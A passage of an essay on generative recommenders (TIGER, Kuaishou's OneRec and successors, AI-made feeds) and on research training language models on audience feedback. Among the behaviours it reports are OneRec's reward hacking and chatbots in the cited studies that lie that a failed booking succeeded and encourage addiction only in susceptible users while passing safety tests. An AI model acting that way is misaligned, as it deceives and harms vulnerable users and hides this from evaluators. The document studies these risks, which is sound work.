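The three recommenders compared above all score a list of candidates. A generative recommender reads the user's history and generates the identifier of the next item one token at a time, as a language model generates text. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Generative Recommendation*, use the term more broadly to include systems that explain their recommendations or generate training data. The narrower kind matters more to the dispute over goals, because companies have begun to replace their ranking pipelines with it and usually add a stage of reinforcement learning borrowed from language models.

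### From a video to a code

A language model picks each word from a fixed vocabulary. A service with billions of videos can't treat every video as a word, and people upload new ones all the time. *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) instead gives each item a semantic ID, a code of a few tokens based on the item's content. The paper's system, TIGER, developed largely at Google, first turns a product's title, price, brand and category into a list of numbers, then approximates that list in steps. At each step it finds the closest entry in a table called a codebook, records the entry's position as a token, subtracts the entry and passes the remainder to the next codebook.

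Suppose a video's content were represented by one number, 47. The first codebook holds 20, 40, 60 and 80. The closest is 40, the second entry, so the first token is 2 and the remainder is 7. The second codebook holds −6, −2, 2 and 6. The closest to 7 is 6, the fourth entry, so the second token is 4 and the remainder is 1. The third codebook holds −1, 0 and 1, so the third token is 3. The code is (2, 4, 3). A similar video at 46 gets (2, 4, 2), and a very different one at 22 gets (1, 3, 2).

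TIGER uses three codebooks of 256 entries, each entry a list of 32 numbers, and adds a fourth token to separate items that share a code. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, reads the codes of the items in a user's history and predicts the next code:

p(code) = p(1st token) × p(2nd token, given the 1st) × p(3rd token, given the first two)

A model might give 2 a 60% chance of being the first token and 1 a 40% chance. The most likely code starting with 2 might be (2, 4, 3), at 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 9%, and the most likely code starting with 1 might be (1, 3, 2), at 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 16%. Always choosing the most likely next token would then miss the most likely video. Generative recommenders therefore use beam search, which keeps the few most likely partial codes at each step.

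On three sets of Amazon reviews, TIGER predicted people's next item better than earlier models. It could also recommend items with no history, because a new item shares tokens with familiar ones. Rajput and colleagues expected this sharing to make the model less prone to feedback loops. Semantic IDs are also useful in models that don't generate items. The tutorial *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) lists ranking models at Google, Kuaishou and Meta that take them as inputs and still score candidates.

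### OneRec

*OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a single model meant to replace Kuaishou's staged recommendation pipeline. Kuaishou's engineers reported that more than half of the pipeline's serving resources went to communication and storage, and that its stages pursued conflicting aims among the hundreds that users, creators and the company had. The new model reads a few facts about the user, the last 20 videos, 256 videos that the user responded to strongly, and a compressed record of up to 100,000 more. It then generates a three-token code.

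A model that learns to predict the next video in the logs learns to imitate the system that filled them. To get past the old pipeline, the engineers added reinforcement learning. They trained a second network to predict a user's responses to a video and combine them into one number, the P-Score. For 1% of users in the training stream, OneRec generates 512 videos and the reward model scores each one. Training then makes a video more or less likely according to its advantage:

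advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

For three videos scoring 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the advantages are about 1.2, 0 and −1.2. This is a modified form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method for training language models.

OneRec can learn from the 512 videos without anyone watching them, because it uses a forecast of how people would respond. YouTube's REINFORCE system could learn only from videos that people had seen. OneRec's generator can learn to exploit errors in the forecast, which AI researchers call reward hacking. In one test, the reward was the predicted chance that someone would watch. Letting the model learn from its own latest outputs, rather than from an older copy's, raised that prediction by 5.6% but time in the app by only 0.04%. The engineers attributed the difference to slight reward hacking.

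Reinforcement learning also made the model generate more codes that match no video. Most possible codes are invalid in this way, because three levels of 8,192 tokens each, one of the sizes the engineers tried, give about 550 billion codes for a catalog of billions of videos. After the new training, more than half of the model's outputs were invalid. A separate reward for valid codes raised the valid share to 95%.

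Kuaishou tested OneRec for a week on 5% of the traffic of its main app and its lighter version, Kuaishou Lite. One version showed what the model generated, and another let the reward model choose among the generated videos. The figures are changes from the old pipeline:

| Measure | Generation only | Generation, then selection |
|---|---|---|
| Time in app, Kuaishou | +0.01% | +0.54% |
| Time in app, Kuaishou Lite | +0.06% | +1.24% |
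| Likes, Kuaishou | −2.00% | +2.43% |
| Comments, Kuaishou | −1.56% | +5.27% |

People spent as much time with generation alone as with the old pipeline, and the new design cost about a tenth as much to run. But the gains came from scoring candidates at the end, a step that generation was supposed to make unnecessary. *PSG* (2026), about a later Kuaishou system, puts average use of the main app at over two hours a day, so a gain of 0.54% is about 40 seconds per person a day. That is large by the company's standards, since a gain of 0.1% is typically enough to launch a new model.

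Kuaishou later used OneRec for about 25% of requests on the two apps. It used OneRec for all requests in its local-services business, where sales had risen by 21% in a test.

The engineers kept some control over what the model favored. Without filters, OneRec showed more videos from content farms, which mostly repost and clip other material, so the engineers lowered the reward for these videos whenever their share passed a target. This cut the videos' exposure by 9.6% and left watch time stable. The engineers also still set weights by hand. These weights determine how much each kind of response counts in training the P-Score, whereas Facebook's staff had put theirs directly into the ranking formula.

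### What changed after OneRec

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) appeared two months later. The first model had used about 98% of its computation to process the user's history, and the new design cut total computation by 94%, which made much larger models practical. The engineers also changed the source of the reward from the P-Score to how people responded to the videos they were shown.

The new reward compares how long a user played a video with how long she played earlier videos of similar length. If she played a one-minute video for 40 seconds, and had played 80% of her earlier videos of about that length for 40 seconds or less, the video scores 0.8. Videos with scores in the top quarter of a training batch get a reward of +1, videos she marked as disliked get −1, and the rest get 0. In the live test, V2 raised time in the app by 0.47% on Kuaishou and 0.74% on Kuaishou Lite, compared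 with the first OneRec.

The new model's effect on users depended on the reward it was trained with. In a separate comparison on the main app, training V2 on the reward model's scores raised comments by 15.5% and time in the app by 0.27%, while training it on viewing raised comments by 0.9% and time in the app by 0.30%.

When Kuaishou used V2 for every request from a test group, views of new videos fell by 45% on the main app and 37% on Kuaishou Lite, compared with the first OneRec. Sharing tokens with familiar items did not protect new videos here, even if it helped new items on Amazon reviews. In the DeepMind simulation of feedback loops, a steady supply of new items slowed the drift of users' interests, so a feed that shows fewer of them may let interests narrow faster even if its training never rewards narrowing.

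*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes one remedy, which Kuaishou tested on Kwai, its app in Brazil. The company added separate decoders for watch time, sharing and new videos, each with a fixed quota of candidates. The measure for new videos rose by 2.1%, and time in the app by 0.37%. Generated candidates made up 57% of what people saw there, but they still passed through ranking and re-ranking stages. Kuaishou's main app also still had a re-ranking stage in 2026, where the system in *PSG* proposes sequences of six videos from 60 candidates and an evaluator chooses among them.

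By then the design had spread across Kuaishou's businesses. *OneMall* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to shopping, where it raised sales by 14.7% for product listings, 10.3% for short videos and 4.9% for live streams. *OneLive* (2026) covers live streams in general, and *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) adapts V2's decoder to choose ads. *PIT* (2026), which makes the codes depend on the user, describes V2 as its production baseline.

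Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, moved the reward out of training altogether. As the model writes a code, their software ranks each possible token by

log(probability of the token) + predicted reward / β

where a smaller β gives the reward more influence. In the earlier example the first token was 2 with a 60% chance or 1 with a 40% chance. If the predicted rewards are 0.2 and 0.8 and β is 1, the totals are −0.31 and −0.12, so 1 goes ahead. Kuaishou has deployed this method, and its engineers can switch from clicks to, say, gifts for streamers without retraining the generator. An auditor who examined only the generator would therefore not learn what the service was optimizing.

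*OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a version that writes its reasoning in words before it recommends. It infers the likely interests behind a user's history and how they have developed, then writes the code of a video, product, ad or live stream. Reasoning first did not improve two earlier models of this kind, but it does improve OneReason after separate reinforcement learning for each kind of item and a further stage to combine the results. Its recommendation tests still measure whether it predicts the next items the user engages with.

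### One step or many

These systems mostly don't plan further ahead than earlier recommenders, although reinforcement learning has a bigger part in them than it had in most earlier ones. OneRec learns over a sequence of three tokens, which make up the code for one video. It receives a single reward after the last token, which is a prediction of the user's response to that video. Its objective doesn't include the sum of later rewards, discounted by a factor γ, that makes a learner long-horizon.

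In the example of items A and B, a reward model trained on immediate responses scores A higher for newcomers, so GRPO trains the generator to output A's code, and further training makes it do so more reliably. The generator would learn to output B's code only if B's reward included the later clicks.

V2's reward comes from real viewing, but it has the same limit. If one video makes someone keener on the next ten, the reward for that goes to those ten. V2 also compares each viewing with the user's own past, so someone who became keener on everything would score higher only until her history caught up. The reward therefore gives the model little reason to make people keener in general. The V2 engineers concede that their model doesn't optimize long-term value directly and relies on a rule that ties immediate behavior to later results. The rule is based on the close correlation of play time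 with time in the app and with LT7, a seven-day retention measure.

Matveev and colleagues say that OxygenREC, another deployed system, is trained to agree with a ranking model, as they said of OneRec. They also say that the reinforcement learning in OneRec-Think, a forerunner of OneReason, mostly directs its reasoning toward predicting the next interaction. They were promoting their own method, but the V2 engineers' concession supports their account, and so do other papers. In *OneMall*, the existing ranking model supplies the reward. *OneLive* uses the deployed ranking model's scores as one measure of success. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains on scores from a fixed "teacher" model and defines the task as recommending the next item.

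Some versions are even closer to ordinary prediction. *MiniOneRec* (Kong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source system that gets a reward of 1 for generating the item the user chose next and 0 for any other, plus a term that penalizes wrong items more when the model was confident in them. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* that, with rewards of this type, their model learned nothing from more than 70% of its training examples. If every generated code starts with the wrong token, none can match the right item, so all the rewards are zero and no code has an advantage over another. They fixed most of these cases by giving the model the first part of the correct code during training. This helps the model predict the next item but does not address what the user does afterward.

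| System | What the reward measures | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| OneRec | Learned forecast of responses to a video | That video |
| OneRec-V2 | Play time and dislikes | That video |
| OneMall | Ranking model's forecast | That item |
| MiniOneRec | Match with the user's actual choice | Next item |
| VK music model | Likes and listening | One session |

The VK model in the last row scores songs and does not use semantic IDs.

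The outer loop of testing and selecting new versions covers a longer period than the models' training rewards. Kuaishou judges new versions mainly by time in the app and LT7, and treats a 0.01% change in LT7 as meaningful. *PIT* reports a 24-day test. A version that brought people back by changing their tastes could win such a test, even though its training would not have rewarded it for changing them.

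### Attempts to look further

*GenRec* (2026) describes Netflix's attempt to account for long-term outcomes in the ordinary training of a ranker built on a language model. The engineers feared that training on raw viewing records would favor binge-watching over discovery, or immediate clicks over retention. They therefore use separate models to estimate how strongly each kind of engagement correlates with long-term outcomes, and give the more strongly correlated kinds more weight in training. Starting an unfamiliar series might count for more than playing the tenth episode of a familiar one. They chose this method over full reinforcement learning because it is easier to deploy and maintain.

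These weights give the ranker a longer horizon only to the extent that the correlations are causal. People who start unfamiliar series might have kept their subscriptions anyway, in which case favoring those series would not keep anyone subscribed longer.

The VK researchers trained their model directly on the discounted sum of rewards over a listening session. They avoided semantic IDs because good codes require good descriptions of the content, and using several tokens per song takes more computation. Their results suggest that a longer horizon is not enough by itself. Without off-policy correction, their REINFORCE model's estimated reward fell from 0.631 to 0.613 per session, slightly below that of the model trained only to predict songs that people would like or finish. V2 makes no such correction for videos that the older pipeline chose. Its engineers can't recover how likely that pipeline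 was to show them, so they set the ratio to 1. Training V2 on sums of later rewards would make that shortcut riskier, because the older pipeline would also have chosen the videos that followed.

Matveev and colleagues plan to compare their offline estimates with live tests on a short-video platform. They also suggest combining the policy and the model of listeners' responses in one network, which could then generate several possible sessions and estimate the value of each.

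Kuaishou's 2023 retention policy, RLUR, adjusts the weights in a ranking formula according to how soon people come back, counting all later sessions. OneRec replaces that kind of formula with the P-Score, which covers responses to a single video, so the newer and much larger system may optimize over a shorter horizon. Engineers could lengthen the horizon without changing the generator's design by including in the P-Score a forecast of the time until the user's next visit. GRPO would then train OneRec to favor videos that bring people back sooner, including any that do so by changing what they want.

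## Feeds that produce the content itself

OneRec outputs a code that is useful only if it matches an uploaded video. A system that makes the video itself doesn't have this limit. Companies already run feeds in which AI makes every item, but people write the prompts and software ranks the results. Researchers have gone further with text, training language models on the responses of simulated audiences. There seems to be no public evidence that any large feed trains its generator on the responses of real viewers.

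### Making instead of choosing

Hou and colleagues list dependence on a fixed set of candidates as one of the weaknesses of older recommenders, and creating personalized content as one of the new tasks that generative models allow. A catalog of billions of videos already has something for most tastes, so a generator may add little for someone who wants football highlights. It adds more when the item would not otherwise have been made.

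Creators don't make videos for one person because a single view earns far less than a video costs to make. Suppose a video costs $50 and earns $2 per thousand views, so it needs 25,000 views to break even. A generated video that costs 50 cents would need 250. At these invented prices, a video generated for a single viewer would still cost 250 times what it earns. Text is much cheaper to generate, and a sale is worth more than a view, so content fitted to one user is more likely to appear in advertisements and chat.

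A system that makes its own items has more ways to do well within its horizon, though the horizon itself is no longer. In the example of items A and B, a generator trained on the next click would search for a better A, perhaps one that newcomers click 60% of the time. One trained over a long horizon would search for a better B, perhaps one that raises later clicks to 90% instead of 70%. A policy that learns from logs can find such an item only if somebody has already made something close to it, whereas a generator can try things that nobody has uploaded. If B is a language course, the generator might find a less boring first lesson.

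Tailoring items to individuals also makes it harder to learn which ones work. A company needs more than 40,000 views of each version to reliably tell a click rate of 1.2% from one of 1.0%, but an item made for one person gets only one response. The company would therefore have to learn about kinds of items by rewarding the generator based on predicted responses, as Kuaishou did with OneRec. Kuaishou could discard any code OneRec produced that matched no video, but a video generator has no equivalent check because everything it outputs is a video.

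In an ordinary feed, the company's objective also affects the content only through the people who create it. A ranker that favors angry posts can promote them only if people write them, and some people won't, because they have reputations to protect or could be sued. Creators also notice what the ranking rewards and complain about it in public. But many creators are no safeguard, including the companies behind the fake political stories of 2016. With a generator trained on users' responses, the trial and error those companies did would happen during training, and nobody would have to decide to write a fake story.

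### What exists in late 2026

Meta opened Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos in its Meta AI app, in September 2025. According to Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025), people can write a prompt, remix a video from the feed and share the result, and the feed becomes "more personalized over time". The announcement does not suggest that viewers' responses train the video model. As in other feeds, a person starts each video and a recommender decides who sees it.

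Meta told investors in October 2025 that retention on Vibes looked good and that people were making more than ten times as much media in the app as before, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as 'Superintelligence' Drive Accelerates*. By early February 2026 the company was testing Vibes as a separate app. Social Media Today's *Do you want to scroll through an endless feed* called a later figure of threefold growth in a year a little skewed, because the app had no simple way to make such videos before September. Both figures count what people make, not how many people watch.

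OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced a video model and a companion app on September 30, 2025, days after Vibes. OpenAI now marks the product as unavailable from April 26, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, reports that the company decided in March to close the app because Sora used too much computing power. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had become "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora, and had once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday.

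The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes the closure as part of wider cuts to side projects that needed a lot of servers. The revival would not bring back the feed. According to 杨 (2026), who relays the report in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, OpenAI is negotiating to hand Sora to a startup whose founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former head of research, Bill Peebles. The startup would sell it as a tool for film-makers. The two sides haven't settled the terms, and it is unclear whether the startup would get the model's weights.

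Meta has meanwhile moved on to games with Pocket, an app launched in July 2026 that lets people describe a small game and have AI write the code. Gangwar (2026), in *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences*, notes that the app has a social feed of other people's creations and that the games can use a player's camera and photos. A game that contains the player's own pictures is closer to being made for one person than anything in Vibes. Pocket was available across the US by August, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's Pocket app is now live across the US*.

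The money in AI-generated content is in advertising. PYMNTS reported that Meta's end-to-end automated advertising tools were bringing in revenue at a rate of $60 billion a year in the fall of 2025. That figure doesn't show how many of the ads AI wrote or drew, or whether clicks train the model that makes them. An advertiser can optimize AI-made ads for clicks without training the model, by generating ten versions and letting the ad system keep the one people click most. The clicks then determine which ad runs, but they don't change the generator unless the company trains it on the winning ads.

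Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has forecast much more than his company has released. 404 Media's *Zuckerberg* quotes him telling investors on an earlier call that Meta would add "a whole new category of content, which is AI generated". Goldman (2026), in *Meta beats on Q4 revenue*, reported that in January 2026 he said people would soon open Meta's apps and find an AI that understands them and can show them good content "or even generate great personalized content for you". He also said that Meta was merging language models with its recommenders, and that feeds would eventually help people improve their lives in the ways they want. He was describing plans to investors and didn't say what reward Meta would use to train such a system.

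### Language models that compete for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when the reward is an audience's approval. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, with eight billion parameters each, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from political candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two drafts. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, read both, wrote down their thoughts and picked one. In the simpler of two training methods, El and Zou kept the draft that the majority preferred, discarded the other, and trained the model to make the winner more probable:

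loss = −log p(winning draft, given the product)

The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each of the twenty people thought of the drafts. Neither method's training objective includes a term for truthfulness, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. Both methods are myopic, since the audience judges one message and does not return.

El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new examples of each job, using GPT-4o to flag false or misleading messages. With text feedback, the results were:

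| Job | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | Flagged before training | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The largest change, which El and Zou highlight, is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 17 flagged posts out of 1,024 to about 49. Llama's posts became both more accurate and more popular, so winning an audience doesn't always require more falsehood.

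Some of the other differences are small. Llama's misleading sales pitches went from about 23 to 27, and GPT-4o's count for the untrained model varied between 18 and 26 when El and Zou ran it three times. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. In the elections example, the gain and the rises come from different models.

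El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by demographic traits such as age, sex, education and income. The gains in popularity persisted. Disinformation in campaign statements did not rise on average, and posts that encouraged unsafe behavior became slightly rarer. Populist rhetoric rose in every case with both audiences. El and Zou count it as a harm because it oversimplifies issues and sets groups against each other, though they concede that it can express real public feeling. The amount of harm the training produced therefore depended on the audience the model was trained to please.

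They also showed 925 pairs of sales pitches to people. The trained Llama's pitch won 520 times, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% win rate with the simulated customers. This is good evidence that a gain with a simulated audience can carry over to a human one. The result doesn't show that deception won people over, because only a small share of the pitches were misleading and participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy.

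A simulated audience lets researchers see what a generator will learn to do when its audience has certain weaknesses, before a company tries this on real people. It can't show how common those weaknesses are. Simulated customers never receive the product, so they never find out that the case isn't silicone, and El and Zou note that real people might recognize made-up claims and punish them. Because a language model plays all the simulated people, they may also prefer text that resembles its own. Their personalities are fixed, so this experiment can't show whether a generator could change what people want.

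### Two users in a hundred

In an earlier experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model does when it can tell its users apart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The models, mostly Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, are old and small by now. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version and trained it on the ratings.

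The chatbots started with ordinary safety training, but lost much of its effect within a few rounds of further training. One was supposed to book tickets with a tool that failed. Simulated users gave it bad ratings when it reported the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Another advised people with problems such as addiction, and learned to encourage the habit when that pleased them.

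Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the advice setting susceptible, meaning that they would reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% sound advice. Suppose 98 of 100 users give a thumbs-up only to sound advice and the other two only to encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 thumbs-ups, but a chatbot that can tell the groups apart can earn all 100. Being a small minority therefore doesn't protect vulnerable users from a system that can treat users differently.

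A recommender could single out the same people, but it could show them only what others had made. A generator can write to one person about their situation, and harm is harder to detect because nobody else sees the message. When 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxicity than it had before training. If an investigator opened 50 test accounts resembling typical users, there would be a 36% chance that none resembled the susceptible 2%. EU officials could study TikTok's feed without its algorithm because anyone could watch its videos, but studying a feed of private items would require records from the company.

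Williams and colleagues tried chatbot conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute the lack of an increase to unstable training. Their results are about pleasing a user now, and don't show whether a generator would learn to change a user to get more reward later.

They had no real users either, and say that using them would have been costly and possibly unethical. They argue that the result matters as long as some small share of real people would reward harmful answers. This is a weaker assumption than El and Zou need, and it is plausible, since most people have at some point wanted encouragement for a bad idea. Developers have already retrained chatbots on feedback from live users, and Williams and colleagues cite 2023 work by Irvine and others among the documented cases. Chatbots are therefore the nearest thing to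 a deployed generator that learns from its audience.

### Rankings, traps and limits

"Ranking" still describes Vibes, where software orders videos that people have prompted. It describes El and Zou's models less well, because although the audience ranked drafts during training, a finished model can write a single message with nothing to rank it against. A feed that generates its own content would probably keep some ranking, since OneRec did better when a second model chose among its outputs. But describing such a feed as ranking would leave out the more important step of generating the content.

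The legal argument for passivity would also be harder to make. Section 230 covers content provided by someone else, and a company whose model makes a video from its own inferences about the viewer would struggle to name another provider. Vibes is a less clear case because a user writes the prompt.

Seaver's comparison to a trap fits better, because the company still wants users to return. But in the traps he drew on, the hunter knows what the bait is. A company that generates items for each user might never have seen the ones that brought a particular person back. Its staff could read the reward function and the instructions without learning what the software showed that person.

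Critics reply that companies still set the objective and the limits, and there is evidence for this. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the company's checks rejected the job because it involved elections. OpenAI also shut down a feed when it cost too much. Kuaishou cut the reward for content farms when their videos became too common. Companies that can do these things are responsible for what their generators make, including items that no employee has seen.

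But the experiments also show that safeguards can fail, including El and Zou's instructions to their models to be truthful. El and Zou also report that OpenAI had no comparable block on training a model to sell things or attract attention. Williams and colleagues found that mixing in safety training, up to 75% of the data, did little to improve the advice chatbot. Having another model discard harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but the booking chatbot stopped lying and instead began asking users whether they really wanted to travel.

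Limits of this kind work when the output can be checked against a reference. A shop can compare a pitch with the product description and find that the description never mentions silicone. A company has no such reference for checking whether a story written for a lonely man will make him more eager to return the next day. To find out, it would need probe videos like those in the year-long test, made by people or at least by a generator not trained on his responses.
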